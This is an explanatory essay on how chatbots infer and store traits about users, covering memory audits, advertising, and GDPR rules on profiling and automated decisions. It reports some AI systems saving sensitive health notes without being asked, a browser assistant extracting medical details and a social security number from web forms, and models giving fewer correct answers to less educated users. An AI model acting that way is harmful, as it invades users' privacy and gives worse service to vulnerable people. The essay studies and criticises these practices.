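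Under the aim reading, the route would seldom decide anything, because what counts is whether the company set out to assess its users.

How the difference arises matters less under equality law. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts people of one sex or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. A user who got worse advice through such a practice would not have to show that the model had inferred anything about her. She would have to show a real disadvantage to her group, though, and a difference of a few hundred dollars in a recommended salary might not be enough. The company could also defend some topic effects by arguing that the topic is relevant to the question. If a user has just mentioned a tight budget, a chatbot should probably take that into account when she asks about hotels, but not when she asks what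 a job is worth.

### Stereotypes against stated identities

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) describes an earlier experiment close to the test with the knitting man. It used 14,000 conversations, built from templates, in which a simulated user asks about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In some, the items fit a stereotype of a group, such as miso soup for Asian users. In others, the user first states one identity and then mentions things associated with another, such as a man who is keen on clothing design. The experiment tested three small models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

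When users who had stated no identity asked directly "What is my race?" or "What is my gender?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. For some groups, the stereotypes did affect answers to indirect questions. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian items, Llama responded to a request for a story about a festival "from my culture" with Korean street food and K-pop. So the nurse could not find out what a chatbot has inferred about her by asking it, because it might decline to guess and still tailor its next answer to an inferred trait.

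Stating an identity reduced the influence of stereotypes but did not remove it. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped gender more often in its indirect answers despite what the user had said, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. Llama and OLMo showed no consistent increase, although gender stereotypes also shifted their activations. In general, stereotypes affected the models' activations more than their answers.

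These results show that stereotyped cues can change answers, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. The simulated user brings up one stereotype after another for six rounds, and in the indirect questions asks for something suited to "my background" or "my culture", which a model can hardly provide without guessing the user's background or asking about it. A question about savings accounts gives a model much less reason to guess.

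### The same words in a different voice

Speech can avoid the topic problem because two people can read out the same sentence. Ambilduke and colleagues compared four versions of each request: the voice alone, the voice with the speaker's age or gender written into the prompt, a plain transcript, and a transcript with the same label. A difference between the answers to the voice alone and to the plain transcript shows what the sound adds.

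The speaker's voice added little. On average across the eight models, it raised the share of stereotyped choices by 4 percentage points for elderly speakers and 2.1 for women, and lowered the share slightly for young speakers and men. The written label had a much larger effect, raising the share by 20.1 points for elderly speakers and 9.2 for young ones compared with the voice alone. For gender, the label added less than 5 points. The plain transcripts produced much the same pattern as the voices, so most of the stereotyping seems to come from the underlying text model.

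The models were not much better at using the voice when asked to. In one task, they had to choose which of two products suited the speaker, when the products differed only in a label such as "men's" or "women's". They were right 66.4% of the time for women and 51.1% for men, although most of the models could tell male and female voices apart when asked to classify them. They made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated the speaker's gender.

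When the researchers asked for answers in a style suited to the speaker's age, speech input pushed the models towards the children's style whether the speaker was a child or an adult. Ambilduke and colleagues suggest that training on speech may favour a chatty tone, which resembles the children's style. If they are right, an elderly user who gets a childish answer could easily conclude that the system had judged her by her voice, when it answers everyone that way.

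The researchers did not test the voice modes of ChatGPT or Gemini. The weak effect is also not necessarily reassuring, since a later model that uses voices better when asked might also use them more without being asked.

### Political views

The evidence about politics comes from a very small experiment with ChatGPT. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up accounts running GPT-4o for two invented users. One opposed abortion and diversity programmes, put gun rights ahead of gun control and worried about vaccination. The other held the opposite views. Neither user named a party. They supplied the views through custom instructions in one version and through memory in another, then asked eight questions on other subjects, with a third, blank user for comparison.

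Two users, one with conservative views in their custom instructions and one with liberal views, asked ChatGPT how to improve America. It suggested finishing physical border barriers to the conservative user, and automatic voter registration and investment in clean energy to the liberal one. Neither user had said anything about borders or energy. ChatGPT seems to have inferred other opinions that usually accompany the stated ones in American politics, which comes close to predicting a political orientation. When the question was a more factual one, about the effects of climate change, the two users got very similar answers.

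To measure similarity, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu divided the number of distinct words that two answers shared by the number of distinct words in both together:

J = shared words / all distinct words

The overlap score is 1 if two answers use exactly the same vocabulary and 0 if they share no words. Answers to the two versions of the conservative user had an average overlap of 0.23. Answers to the conservative and liberal users with memory had an average overlap of 0.24, so by this measure, answers to opposed users were no less alike than two answers to the same user. The measure is crude because it treats "border" and "the" as equally informative, but a bigger problem is that most questions got only one answer per condition. When the researchers asked for news stories again on another day, they got mostly different ones. Repeating the question a few dozen times for each user would show whether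 the striking border example was typical.

Newer models may behave differently. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than its predecessors and stayed close to objective when prompts were neutral or slightly slanted. That test varied the slant of the question, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would answer a neutral question differently for users with different known opinions, which is what matters for implicit personalization.

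### Style, recommendations and quality

Many differences between answers are harmless. If one person writes in short, plain sentences and another in technical jargon, it usually makes sense to reply to each in kind, as people do with each other. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), a study of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, measured how much new vocabulary a reply introduces. Human replies scored 0.757, against 0.730 for the largest chat version of Llama 3 and 0.760 for Gemma 3 12B, so the models kept to their users' words about as closely as people do. Matching a user's style doesn't require guessing who the user is. It stops being harmless when simplifying an answer removes something the user needed, such as the sentence about fees in a reply about pension funds.

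Recommendations are more contentious. Eloundou and colleagues mention that a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Some users would like that and others would find it insulting, and the model can't tell which from the name alone. Researchers also disagree about this kind of tailoring. Ambilduke and colleagues accept demographic tailoring only when the user asks for it. They point out that another benchmark for speech models rewards answers tailored to the speaker's gender even without a request, so the same answer could pass one test and fail the other.

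Worse service is the hardest change to defend, because nobody benefits from a less accurate answer. The most direct test is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), which placed short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B. According to the summary by Neplenbroek and colleagues, the models gave fewer factual answers when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or a home country outside the United States. The biographies stated these traits, so the result does not show that models infer them and then answer less well. All three models are also old.

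The benefits questions provide weaker but more recent evidence. They contain all the facts that determine eligibility, so each has one right answer. If a model answers yes more often for one group than for another on the same question, it must be wrong more often for one of them. These gaps were small in the 2026 experiment, at most about five percentage points. The speech models transcribed and answered questions about equally well for most groups of speakers, although one, DeSTA2.5, did noticeably worse with accents. Refusals are harder to assess, because experiments that require a yes, a no or a single number give a model little opportunity to refuse.

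| Change in the answer | Size of the effect | How well shown |
|---|---|---|
| Style follows the user's wording | Similar to human conversation | Well shown in open models from 2024 and 2025 |
| Advice depends on an earlier topic | Large for individuals, small between groups | Well shown in open models, including one from 2026 |
| Content depends on a first name | Very small on ordinary requests | Shown up to GPT-5.5, but only by OpenAI |
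| Stereotyped hobbies outweigh a stated gender | Up to 26 points on questions that invite a guess | One small model from 2024 |
| Stereotyping depends on the voice | A few points | Eight speech models, with synthetic voices |
| Suggestions follow inferred politics | Unclear, with too few answers | One small experiment with GPT-4o |
| Fewer correct answers for less educated users | Shown for stated traits | Only models from 2023 and 2024 |

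Case 2 involves a leading commercial chatbot, a user who states nothing about herself, and open-ended advice about money. Researchers have mostly tested these separately. The experiments with real conversations used smaller open models and short answers, while OpenAI's tests of its own models varied only the user's name. A convincing test of case 2 would ask a current chatbot the nurse's question many times, both in her own words and with the same facts rewritten in a young man's style, and count how often the chatbot recommends shares in response to each version.

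## Stored memory and its reuse for advertising

A chatbot with memory is designed to carry information from one conversation to the next, which researchers who test whether answers change prevent by starting a fresh conversation for each trial. Something the nurse writes in March can affect an answer in June, and a guess about her can stay in her account for years instead of disappearing when the conversation ends. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer some form of memory. ChatGPT had it first, and OpenAI has since changed how it works twice.

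### From a list of notes to a running summary

In the original version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, the model could add short items to a list of "saved memories" during a conversation. It relied on strong cues, such as a user writing "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of the current system, these items tended to go stale, so someone long back from Singapore might still get dinner suggestions there. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and picks out what to keep without waiting for a request. The 2026 system builds on that process and keeps a summary that it updates as time passes. Some users can switch back to the old list.

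One can write the updating as

Mₙ = u(Mₙ₋₁, cₙ)

where Mₙ is what the system remembers after conversation n, cₙ is that conversation, and u is the process that combines the two. When the user asks something new, the software looks for relevant parts of Mₙ and adds them to the context. It doesn't do this for every answer, only when the extra information seems likely to help. It can also use a remembered detail to word a web search, for instance by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants.

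OpenAI's main reason for giving ChatGPT memory is that people shouldn't have to introduce themselves every time. In one of its examples, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash control. ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but with memory it names the part that fits the photographer's camera and housing. In another, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore and steers the user away from food halls on the first night because the user dislikes "cramped solo seating". The photography answer depends on what the user owns, while the travel answer depends on what the user is like, although the user may have said so outright.

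Users can read the summary, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes as sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. They can also correct it. Under some answers, a list of sources shows which past chat, file or email contributed. But OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that the sources may not show everything that shaped an answer. Removing information can take several steps:

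| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalize answers | Chats that mention it, and possibly a log of the deleted item for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | The chat disappears | Any saved memory that came from it |
| Switches off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and any saved memories |
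| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information in the summary goes, and memory stops | Past chats, which ChatGPT may draw on again if the user turns memory back on |

A nurse who wants ChatGPT to forget that money makes her anxious therefore has to delete both the note and the conversation it came from. If she mentioned the worry in an email and has connected her Gmail account, she has to deal with the email too.

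### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what the older list contained. They recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Eighty people used their right of access under the GDPR to get copies of their data and donated them. ChatGPT saved each note by calling an internal tool named "bio", which left a trace in the files, so the researchers could find each note and the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 notes belonging to 65 of the 80 people. In the 1,058 conversations that produced these notes, about one user message in eleven led to a note.

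A search of the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory" found that only 84 notes, or 4%, followed such a request. ChatGPT saved the other 96% without one. A word search misses indirect requests like "from now on, answer in Dutch", so the true share of requests is probably somewhat higher, but it would have to be more than ten times higher to change the conclusion that the system initiated most of the notes. OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked.

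OpenAI also said that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information on its own initiative. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o classify every note using the GDPR's definitions. It found sensitive data in 7% of the notes, most often about health, and 54% of the people with notes had at least one sensitive note. That is about 143 of the 2,050 notes, while users had requested only 84 notes in total. Even if all 84 were sensitive, ChatGPT would have saved roughly 60 sensitive notes unasked.

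That calculation depends on GPT-4o's classifications, which are not very reliable. Two of the researchers classified 100 notes by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but the model agreed with them only 74% of the time on average. For a category that makes up 7% of the data, errors at that rate could easily make the figure much too high or too low.

GPT-4o classified 28% of the notes as containing personal data, which is probably far too low as a matter of law. OpenAI keeps even a note such as "prefers short answers" in a particular person's account and uses it to decide how to answer that person, which is enough of a link under *Nowak*. On that view, nearly all 2,050 notes were personal data in OpenAI's hands. The 28% is more useful as a rough estimate of the share of notes that would reveal something personal to a stranger who saw nothing else.

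Psychological content appeared in 52% of the notes. One recorded that the user had "a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions", which is similar to the nurse's "anxious about money". But the seven categories, taken from psychology, are broad and cover preferences, goals and plans as well as emotions and beliefs. A wish to learn Italian could count, so the share of notes in which ChatGPT assessed a user's character could be lower than 52%.

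Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what users had told ChatGPT. This suggests that ChatGPT invents fairly little and weakens the idea that memory consists mostly of guesses. The remaining 16% may still be true, since a reasonable inference can go beyond what someone wrote. The researchers compared notes with conversations but did not ask people whether the notes described them correctly, so a grounded note could still be false, for example if ChatGPT took a joke literally.

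Of the 80 participants, 58 were male, two thirds were under 35, and 15 were 45 or older, so the sample includes few people in the nurse's age group. The audited notes also came from the tool that produced the old list. A system that rewrites a summary from years of chats might record fewer sensitive details or many more, and nobody outside OpenAI appears to have repeated the audit on it.

### What storage adds

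A stored note about the nurse remains after the question that prompted it. In case 3, she can open a page and read "near retirement, anxious about money", which gives her something to correct. It also makes profiling much easier to prove than in case 2, where somebody would have to run hundreds of conversations to show that the chatbot had treated her as a cautious older woman. A fair argument for memory is that she is better off with a visible note than with an invisible guess the system would have made anyway. But many notes exist only because the company wanted to use them later, and she would have no need to correct them if it hadn't saved them.

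Stored traits are often used later in a different context. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, tested this with the ten most popular AI browser assistants, which are extensions that answer questions and summarise pages while a person browses. They revealed a test user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests to the assistants, then checked whether the assistants had picked up these attributes and used them to personalize answers, both in the original context and outside it. In the search experiments, four of the assistants (ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider) did so for all five attributes in both contexts. Harpa personalized answers only in the original context, and Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs of personalizing answers.

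The differences matter more than the total because they show that carrying a guess about someone's wealth from one website to another is a design choice, and that an assistant can be popular without doing it. The test doesn't show how often ordinary browsing would reveal these attributes, since the researchers supplied them deliberately, and the products may have changed since 2025. Vekaria and colleagues define profiling as storing and analysing data to build a holistic view of a user. The GDPR's definition is broader in one respect, because Article 4(4) does not require storage.

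The assistants collected some data that was far more sensitive than the five test attributes. Merlin, for example, extracted what users typed into web forms, including medical information on a university health portal and a social security number on a US tax website.

Mistakes also last longer once a system stores them. The people with notes in the ChatGPT audit had about 32 each on average. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each note has a 5% chance of being wrong and that the errors are independent. The chance that a person has at least one wrong note is then

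1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

or about four in five. Most such errors would be trivial. But in the formula for memory, Mₙ₋₁ goes into Mₙ, so an error persists until the updating process or the user removes it.

A stored note may also lead to conversations that seem to confirm it. If the nurse's note leads the chatbot to suggest cheap cars, she will probably ask follow-up questions about them, and her history will contain more conversations about saving money. A background process that reads this history could conclude that the note was right. No study cited here has measured how often this happens. A system could guard against it by ignoring topics that the chatbot brought up.

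OpenAI's newer design should at least reduce errors caused by the passage of time. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the 2026 system scored 75.1% on accuracy over time, up from 52.2% a year earlier. Recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and ChatGPT followed users' preferences 71.3% of the time, up from 55.3%. The new system still failed about a quarter of the test of accuracy over time. The tests also measure how well ChatGPT uses what users have told it, so they are little help in judging whether a remark like "anxious about money" is fair.

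The change of design matters for case 3. A list of things that users asked ChatGPT to remember would mostly record their instructions. The current system reads past chats to work out what is relevant to a person, and OpenAI lists "implicit preferences" among the things it should respect. In the company's harmless example, someone who lives near San Francisco should get local suggestions. But Article 4(4) also lists preferences, and analysing them is part of this system's design. On the aim reading of "evaluate", the 2026 system is therefore a stronger candidate for profiling than the list it replaced, even though it may well be more accurate and useful.

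Even if it is profiling, it can be lawful. In its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI treats following a user's custom instructions as part of its contract with the user, and personalizing features and content as a legitimate interest. Memory that nobody requested fits better under personalization. If OpenAI relies on legitimate interests for that memory, the nurse can object under Article 21 as well as use the switch in the settings.

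### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

Whether memory changes the people who use it affects how much a company learns, though this is a separate question from whether it is used to evaluate them. In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned participants to one of three versions. The first retained nothing between sessions. The second received a summary of all the person's earlier sessions, regenerated every evening. The third received a persona that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire.

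For these personas, Gemini translated scores from the questionnaire's psychological scales into ordinary language. A score of four out of five could become "often stays on task", and a scale called "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges". The chatbot never received the numerical scores, but these innocent-looking phrases are as much evaluations of the person as the scores were.

Changes in how competent, useful and close participants found the chatbot came mainly from talking to it repeatedly, rather than from personalization. Participants with a personalized version differed in their attitudes and behaviour when seeking advice and sharing information, and the results depended on the type of personalization. The study also summarises an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found that access to past conversations made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as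 a tool, but had no effect on their social and emotional health.

The link with disclosure is the most relevant result here because, if memory changes what people confide, it also changes what the system has to draw on when it writes its next note. The evidence is limited, though. Five days is short compared with years of ordinary use, and the researchers assigned the topics. They planned for 380 people in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting a modest effect but ended up with about 330, so they could have missed small effects.

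### When notes select advertisements

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The ads appear below answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses ads based on their expected relevance and advertisers' bids. It uses the current conversation and, if the user has personalized ads turned on, may also use past chats and memories, which a separate setting can exclude. It also keeps a history of the ads a user has seen and a list of topics for choosing more. The user can view and delete both.

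OpenAI shows ads to pay for the computing that free access requires. Users who don't want ads can subscribe to a more expensive plan or accept lower usage limits on the free plan. The company says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers never see chats or memories, only totals such as views and clicks.

These protections against disclosure are valuable, but they don't affect whether the nurse has been profiled. If OpenAI's software reads "near retirement, anxious about money" and picks an ad for a budget car, it has used a personal assessment to predict what she might buy, even though the car maker learns nothing about her. Case 4 is therefore profiling under all three readings of "evaluate". The note is also far more personal than the Brussels fashion segment that the Working Party called a profile.

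Reusing the note for advertising also changes its purpose. The nurse described her worries to get help with her savings, and the stated reason for keeping the note was to help her again. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, a company that wants to use data for a new purpose without consent must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences, and the safeguards. The link is weak here, because an advertiser pays for her attention whether or not the product suits her. The data also came from a conversation that many people would regard as private. The safeguards are better than usual in online advertising, but they probably don't make up for the weak link and the private context.

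How much harm the new use could do depends partly on whether personal notes make advertising more persuasive. *Tailored to you* summarises two studies with different results. Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive and also affected how much people were willing to pay. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring political arguments to a person's demographics or initial attitudes had only a small effect compared with other factors, such as the choice of model and how its developers trained it. The studies differ in subject and in the traits they tailored to. A note about somebody's fears is more like a psychological profile than a demographic one, so the first result is more worrying for case 4. However, OpenAI's system selects ordinary advertisements rather than having a model write messages for one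 person.

Using stored notes to select ads could also change what a memory system records. A company earns more from notes that predict spending, so whoever decides what the system should record has a reason to favour them. A user's income or approaching retirement is worth more to advertisers than a preference for short answers. OpenAI's advertising principles put user trust ahead of revenue, and there is no evidence that it has designed its memory for advertisers. A regulator could check whether ads influence a memory system by comparing what it records before and after the company introduces them.

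### Advertising in Europe

The nurse would not currently get case 4 from ChatGPT. Ads started reaching free users in Europe in August 2026, but PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* reports that the initial launch in the European Economic Area did not include personalized ads. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that the first ads were based on the current conversation, the user's rough location and the device. OpenAI plans to ask people before it personalizes ads. Under its European policy, it will do so only with consent and may then use past chats, a person's reactions to earlier ads, and information from advertisers, which could include purchases.

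For people who refuse, the company shows "generic" ads based on the current chat, location, time of day and device, and relies on its legitimate interests. These ads need not involve profiling. If the nurse asks about car loans and sees an ad for one, the system has matched the ad to the topic and did not need to assess her finances.

It may still have a legal problem, as the Cologne judgment against Snap suggests. Snap also relied on legitimate interests, and it lost despite calling its ads contextual. Landgericht Köln's *33 O 120/24* (2026) prohibited Snap from using data from its chatbot for advertising without a legal basis, on pain of a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. ChatGPT users also volunteer sensitive data. According to Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, a company needs explicit consent for such data even when the chatbot never asked for it.

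OpenAI's position differs somewhat because it gives European users a choice of ads and does not place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. The exclusion is sensible, but it creates a problem under Article 9, because the software must detect that a conversation is about depression to keep ads away from it. A court might accept that detection as a safeguard. If it didn't, OpenAI would need consent even to identify which conversations to exclude. The judgment binds only Snap, and other courts may disagree with it.

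The same advertising rules involve a much clearer case of profiling than a generic ad. To avoid showing ads to children, OpenAI uses a model that predicts whether a user is under 18 from signals such as their stated age, when they usually use the service and the general topics they discuss. The company designed the model to infer a trait, and the result determines what the user sees. Protecting children helps to justify the prediction, but it is still profiling under Article 4(4).

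Consent will therefore matter most if personalized ads arrive. The Cologne court also prohibited Snap from obtaining consent through pre-ticked boxes, one of which covered ads based on "other activities". A European user would therefore have to turn personalization on herself. LfD Niedersachsen published its warning about personalized ads in chatbots on 1 October 2026, when ChatGPT's personalized ads had apparently not yet reached Germany. The warning is not binding, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it was unaware of the risk.

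A company that promises not to sell conversations may also still let information from them reach other firms through its website. KREMER LEGAL's *Wer liest bei KI-Chatbots mit?* (2026) describes a study by the IMDEA Networks Institute of nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On three of the nine websites, automatically generated summaries of chats reached third parties, and the study identified trackers from companies such as Google, Meta and TikTok. Such a summary can be as short as a title. If the nurse's conversation appears in her sidebar as "Coping with debt before retirement", that title alone would give a tracking company a description of her that an advertiser could use, even if she has switched memory off.

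## When tailoring becomes an automated decision about a person

A bank's refusal to lend to the nurse affects her more seriously than an advertisement for a cheap car, which she can ignore. Article 22 of the GDPR has special rules for automated decisions with consequences that serious. They are much narrower than the rules on profiling, but they can also apply without profiling, as with fines based purely on speed camera evidence.

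### What Article 22 covers

Article 22(1) applies when three things are true:

- there is a decision about a person
- the decision is based solely on automated processing, which may include profiling
- it has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". Its rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but under the Working Party's guidelines, a company can't avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software proposes. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider the relevant data. A loan officer who spends twenty seconds on each file and has never overruled the software is probably not a meaningful reviewer.

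The Working Party's examples of legal effects include cancelling a contract and denying someone a housing benefit. To judge whether an effect is similarly significant, it considers whether the decision seriously affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes people or discriminates against them. Decisions on credit, jobs, health care and university admission can all qualify. Most targeted advertising doesn't, but the Working Party makes an exception for repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty. Case 4 could therefore fall under Article 22 if the system used the nurse's note to sell her expensive credit instead of a car.

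A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person express their point of view, contest the result and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data also require either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, with safeguards in both cases.

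### When a score is already the decision

In case 5, one company both estimates the nurse's chance of repaying a loan and refuses her service. But often one company makes the estimate and another acts on it, so each can say that the other decided. The Court of Justice dealt with this in its December 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21).

A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was too low.

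The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Its main reason was that the applicant could not otherwise have got an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have had to give one, because it would have decided nothing, and the bank could not have given one, because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated scores. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court also read it as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone objects to the decision.

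The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A high refusal rate among people with low scores doesn't prove strong reliance, because the bank may have had other reasons to refuse them. A regulator could use the matched-pair method to test this by taking a hundred applications that the bank would approve, lowering only the score, and counting how many the bank now refuses. The bank draws strongly on the score if it refuses ninety of them, and hardly uses it if it refuses five.

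Suppose a chatbot company sold lenders a reliability rating based on its users' conversations. If banks refused nearly everyone with a low rating, the chatbot company would be making automated decisions about its own users, even though it lends no money. It would also struggle to find a legal ground for those decisions. Rating the nurse for banks isn't necessary for her contract, which is for answers to her questions, so the company would need her explicit consent or a law that authorised the rating. Its duties would then depend on how lenders use the rating, but that is hardly unfair to a company that sells it for use in lending.

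An employer might have a chatbot interview applicants and send the recruiter a sentence such as "not recommended". The Court interpreted "decision" broadly, and this sentence has the same effect as a low score, even though it isn't a probability. Whether Article 22 applies then depends on how the recruiter uses it. If 500 people apply and she reads only the 30 files that the chatbot ranked highest, the software alone has decided the other 470 applications, even if she chooses carefully among the 30.

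An insurer is more likely to charge the nurse more than to refuse her. A premium 3% above normal is probably not significant enough for Article 22, but one she can't afford has the same effect as a refusal. If the rating draws on something she told the chatbot about her health, the stricter conditions for sensitive data also apply.

*SCHUFA* is much less relevant when the user passes on the assessment herself. If the nurse asks a chatbot to summarise her finances and attaches the summary to a loan application, the chatbot company has sent nothing to the bank and may not know the bank is involved. The bank is responsible for how it uses the summary, and she can at least read it before she sends it.

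### The explanation a person can demand

Someone subject to an Article 22 decision is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances inadequate. The questions put to the Court concerned the explanation, so the case gives little guidance on whether being refused such a contract is significant enough for Article 22.

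The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because a layperson couldn't understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

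The suggestion about different data suits language models fairly well, since a company can change one detail and run the model again. Say a lender uses a model that reads the nurse's file, including the note "anxious about money", and recommends refusal. The lender runs the file 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. The model recommends refusal 80 times with the note and 15 times without it. The lender can then tell her that the note probably led to the refusal, which she can understand and dispute.

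If the file contains both "58 years old" and "near retirement", deleting only one may not change the recommendation, because the other still conveys her age. The company could then truthfully report that neither fact mattered on its own and leave her with the false impression that her age was irrelevant. To avoid this, it has to remove overlapping facts together. Asking the model why it recommended refusal is easier but riskier, because the model may give a plausible reason that wasn't the actual cause, and the Court wants an explanation of the principles the company actually applied. Reading the model's activations might one day give a more direct answer, if the methods become reliable enough.

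The right to this explanation is guaranteed only for decisions under Article 22. In case 2, where the nurse's wording made the investment advice more cautious, she could demand the explanation only if the advice was such a decision.

### Whether an answer can be a decision

More cautious advice can cost a lot of money. If the nurse invests €50,000 for nine years at 3% a year instead of 5%, she ends up with about €65,200 instead of €77,600. The higher return would carry more risk, so the gap of roughly €12,300 isn't simply a loss, but it isn't trivial. If a guess about her sex caused the gap, one could argue that the chatbot has decided, without human involvement, how well off she will be at 67.

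That argument is incomplete, because the nurse still has to decide whether to act on the advice. She can ask a follow-up question, consult somebody else or ignore it. Article 22 protects people from being "subject to" a decision, which suggests that someone else has power over the outcome. In *SCHUFA*, the bank relied on the score to decide about another person, whereas the nurse is deciding about herself. A court could extend strong reliance to users who follow whatever a chatbot recommends, but it would then have to treat much ordinary advice as automated decisions. Poorer advice to one group is better handled as a question of fairness or discrimination.

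Once the chatbot has authority to act on its own advice, the same guess about her in effect moves from case 2 to case 5. Suppose she lets an AI agent manage her savings, and it sells her shares because it has guessed that she dislikes risk. Each sale has legal effects, and no human reviewed it. The provider may be able to rely on its contract with her or on her explicit consent, but either way it must give her a way to reach a person who can intervene.

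A refusal looks more like a decision than advice does, because the system withholds something. But if ChatGPT won't discuss a medicine with an adult because it misclassifies them as a teenager, they can usually find the information elsewhere, and the effect is too small for Article 22. A refusal matters more when the chatbot controls access to something people can't get elsewhere. If a benefits office's chatbot wrongly tells a woman she doesn't qualify, she can still apply, but if it closes her application, it has denied her a benefit, which is one of the Working Party's examples of a legal effect. The small differences that researchers found in answers about benefits would matter far more in a system that can close applications than in a general chatbot.

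### Age prediction

OpenAI's model for predicting whether a user is under 18 affects content as well as advertising. The company began rolling it out to ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. Accounts classified as under 18 get stricter limits on content such as graphic violence, sexual or violent role play and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI also applies these limits when it is unsure of a user's age. Adults who are misclassified can have the limits lifted by proving their age to Persona, an identity-checking company, for instance with a selfie. Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, went further in November 2025 and closed open-ended chat to under-18s altogether.

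There is a strong case for systems that predict a user's age. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. Children can easily type a false date of birth, and demanding identity documents from everybody would expose hundreds of millions of adults to a new privacy risk. Predicting age lets most adults use the service without showing those documents.

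The decision to restrict doubtful cases can also be reasonable. Let p be the estimated probability that a user is a child, H the harm of leaving a child unprotected, and C the harm of restricting an adult. Restricting the account does less expected harm than leaving it open when

p > C / (C + H)

If leaving a child unprotected is 19 times as bad as restricting an adult, the company should restrict anyone with more than a 5% chance of being a child. But among users with a 10% chance, it would then restrict nine adults for every child. That is tolerable if the adults can correct the mistake quickly, but much less so if they have no suitable document or don't want to send another company a photo of their face.

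Nobody at OpenAI could review each of these predictions beforehand, so they are solely automated. Whether Article 22 applies then depends on whether they have a legal or similarly significant effect. Losing violent role play is unlikely to count as significant, even for someone who misses it. Closing a paid account ends a contract, which is a legal effect, so an automated ban on a 30-year-old subscriber would qualify. The hardest case is a teenager who loses the only place where they felt able to ask about sex or abuse. The effect on them may be serious, even if the restriction looks like an ordinary content filter to anyone else.

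Under Recital 71 of the GDPR, decisions of this kind should not concern a child, but recitals can't create a prohibition. The Working Party also accepts that companies may sometimes need to make such decisions to protect children's welfare, and a literal reading of the recital would obstruct systems meant to do that. Consent is an awkward legal basis, because the company doubts that the user is old enough to give it. A company would do better to argue that it must know which version of the service it owes the user, or to rely on a law that requires age checks and contains safeguards.

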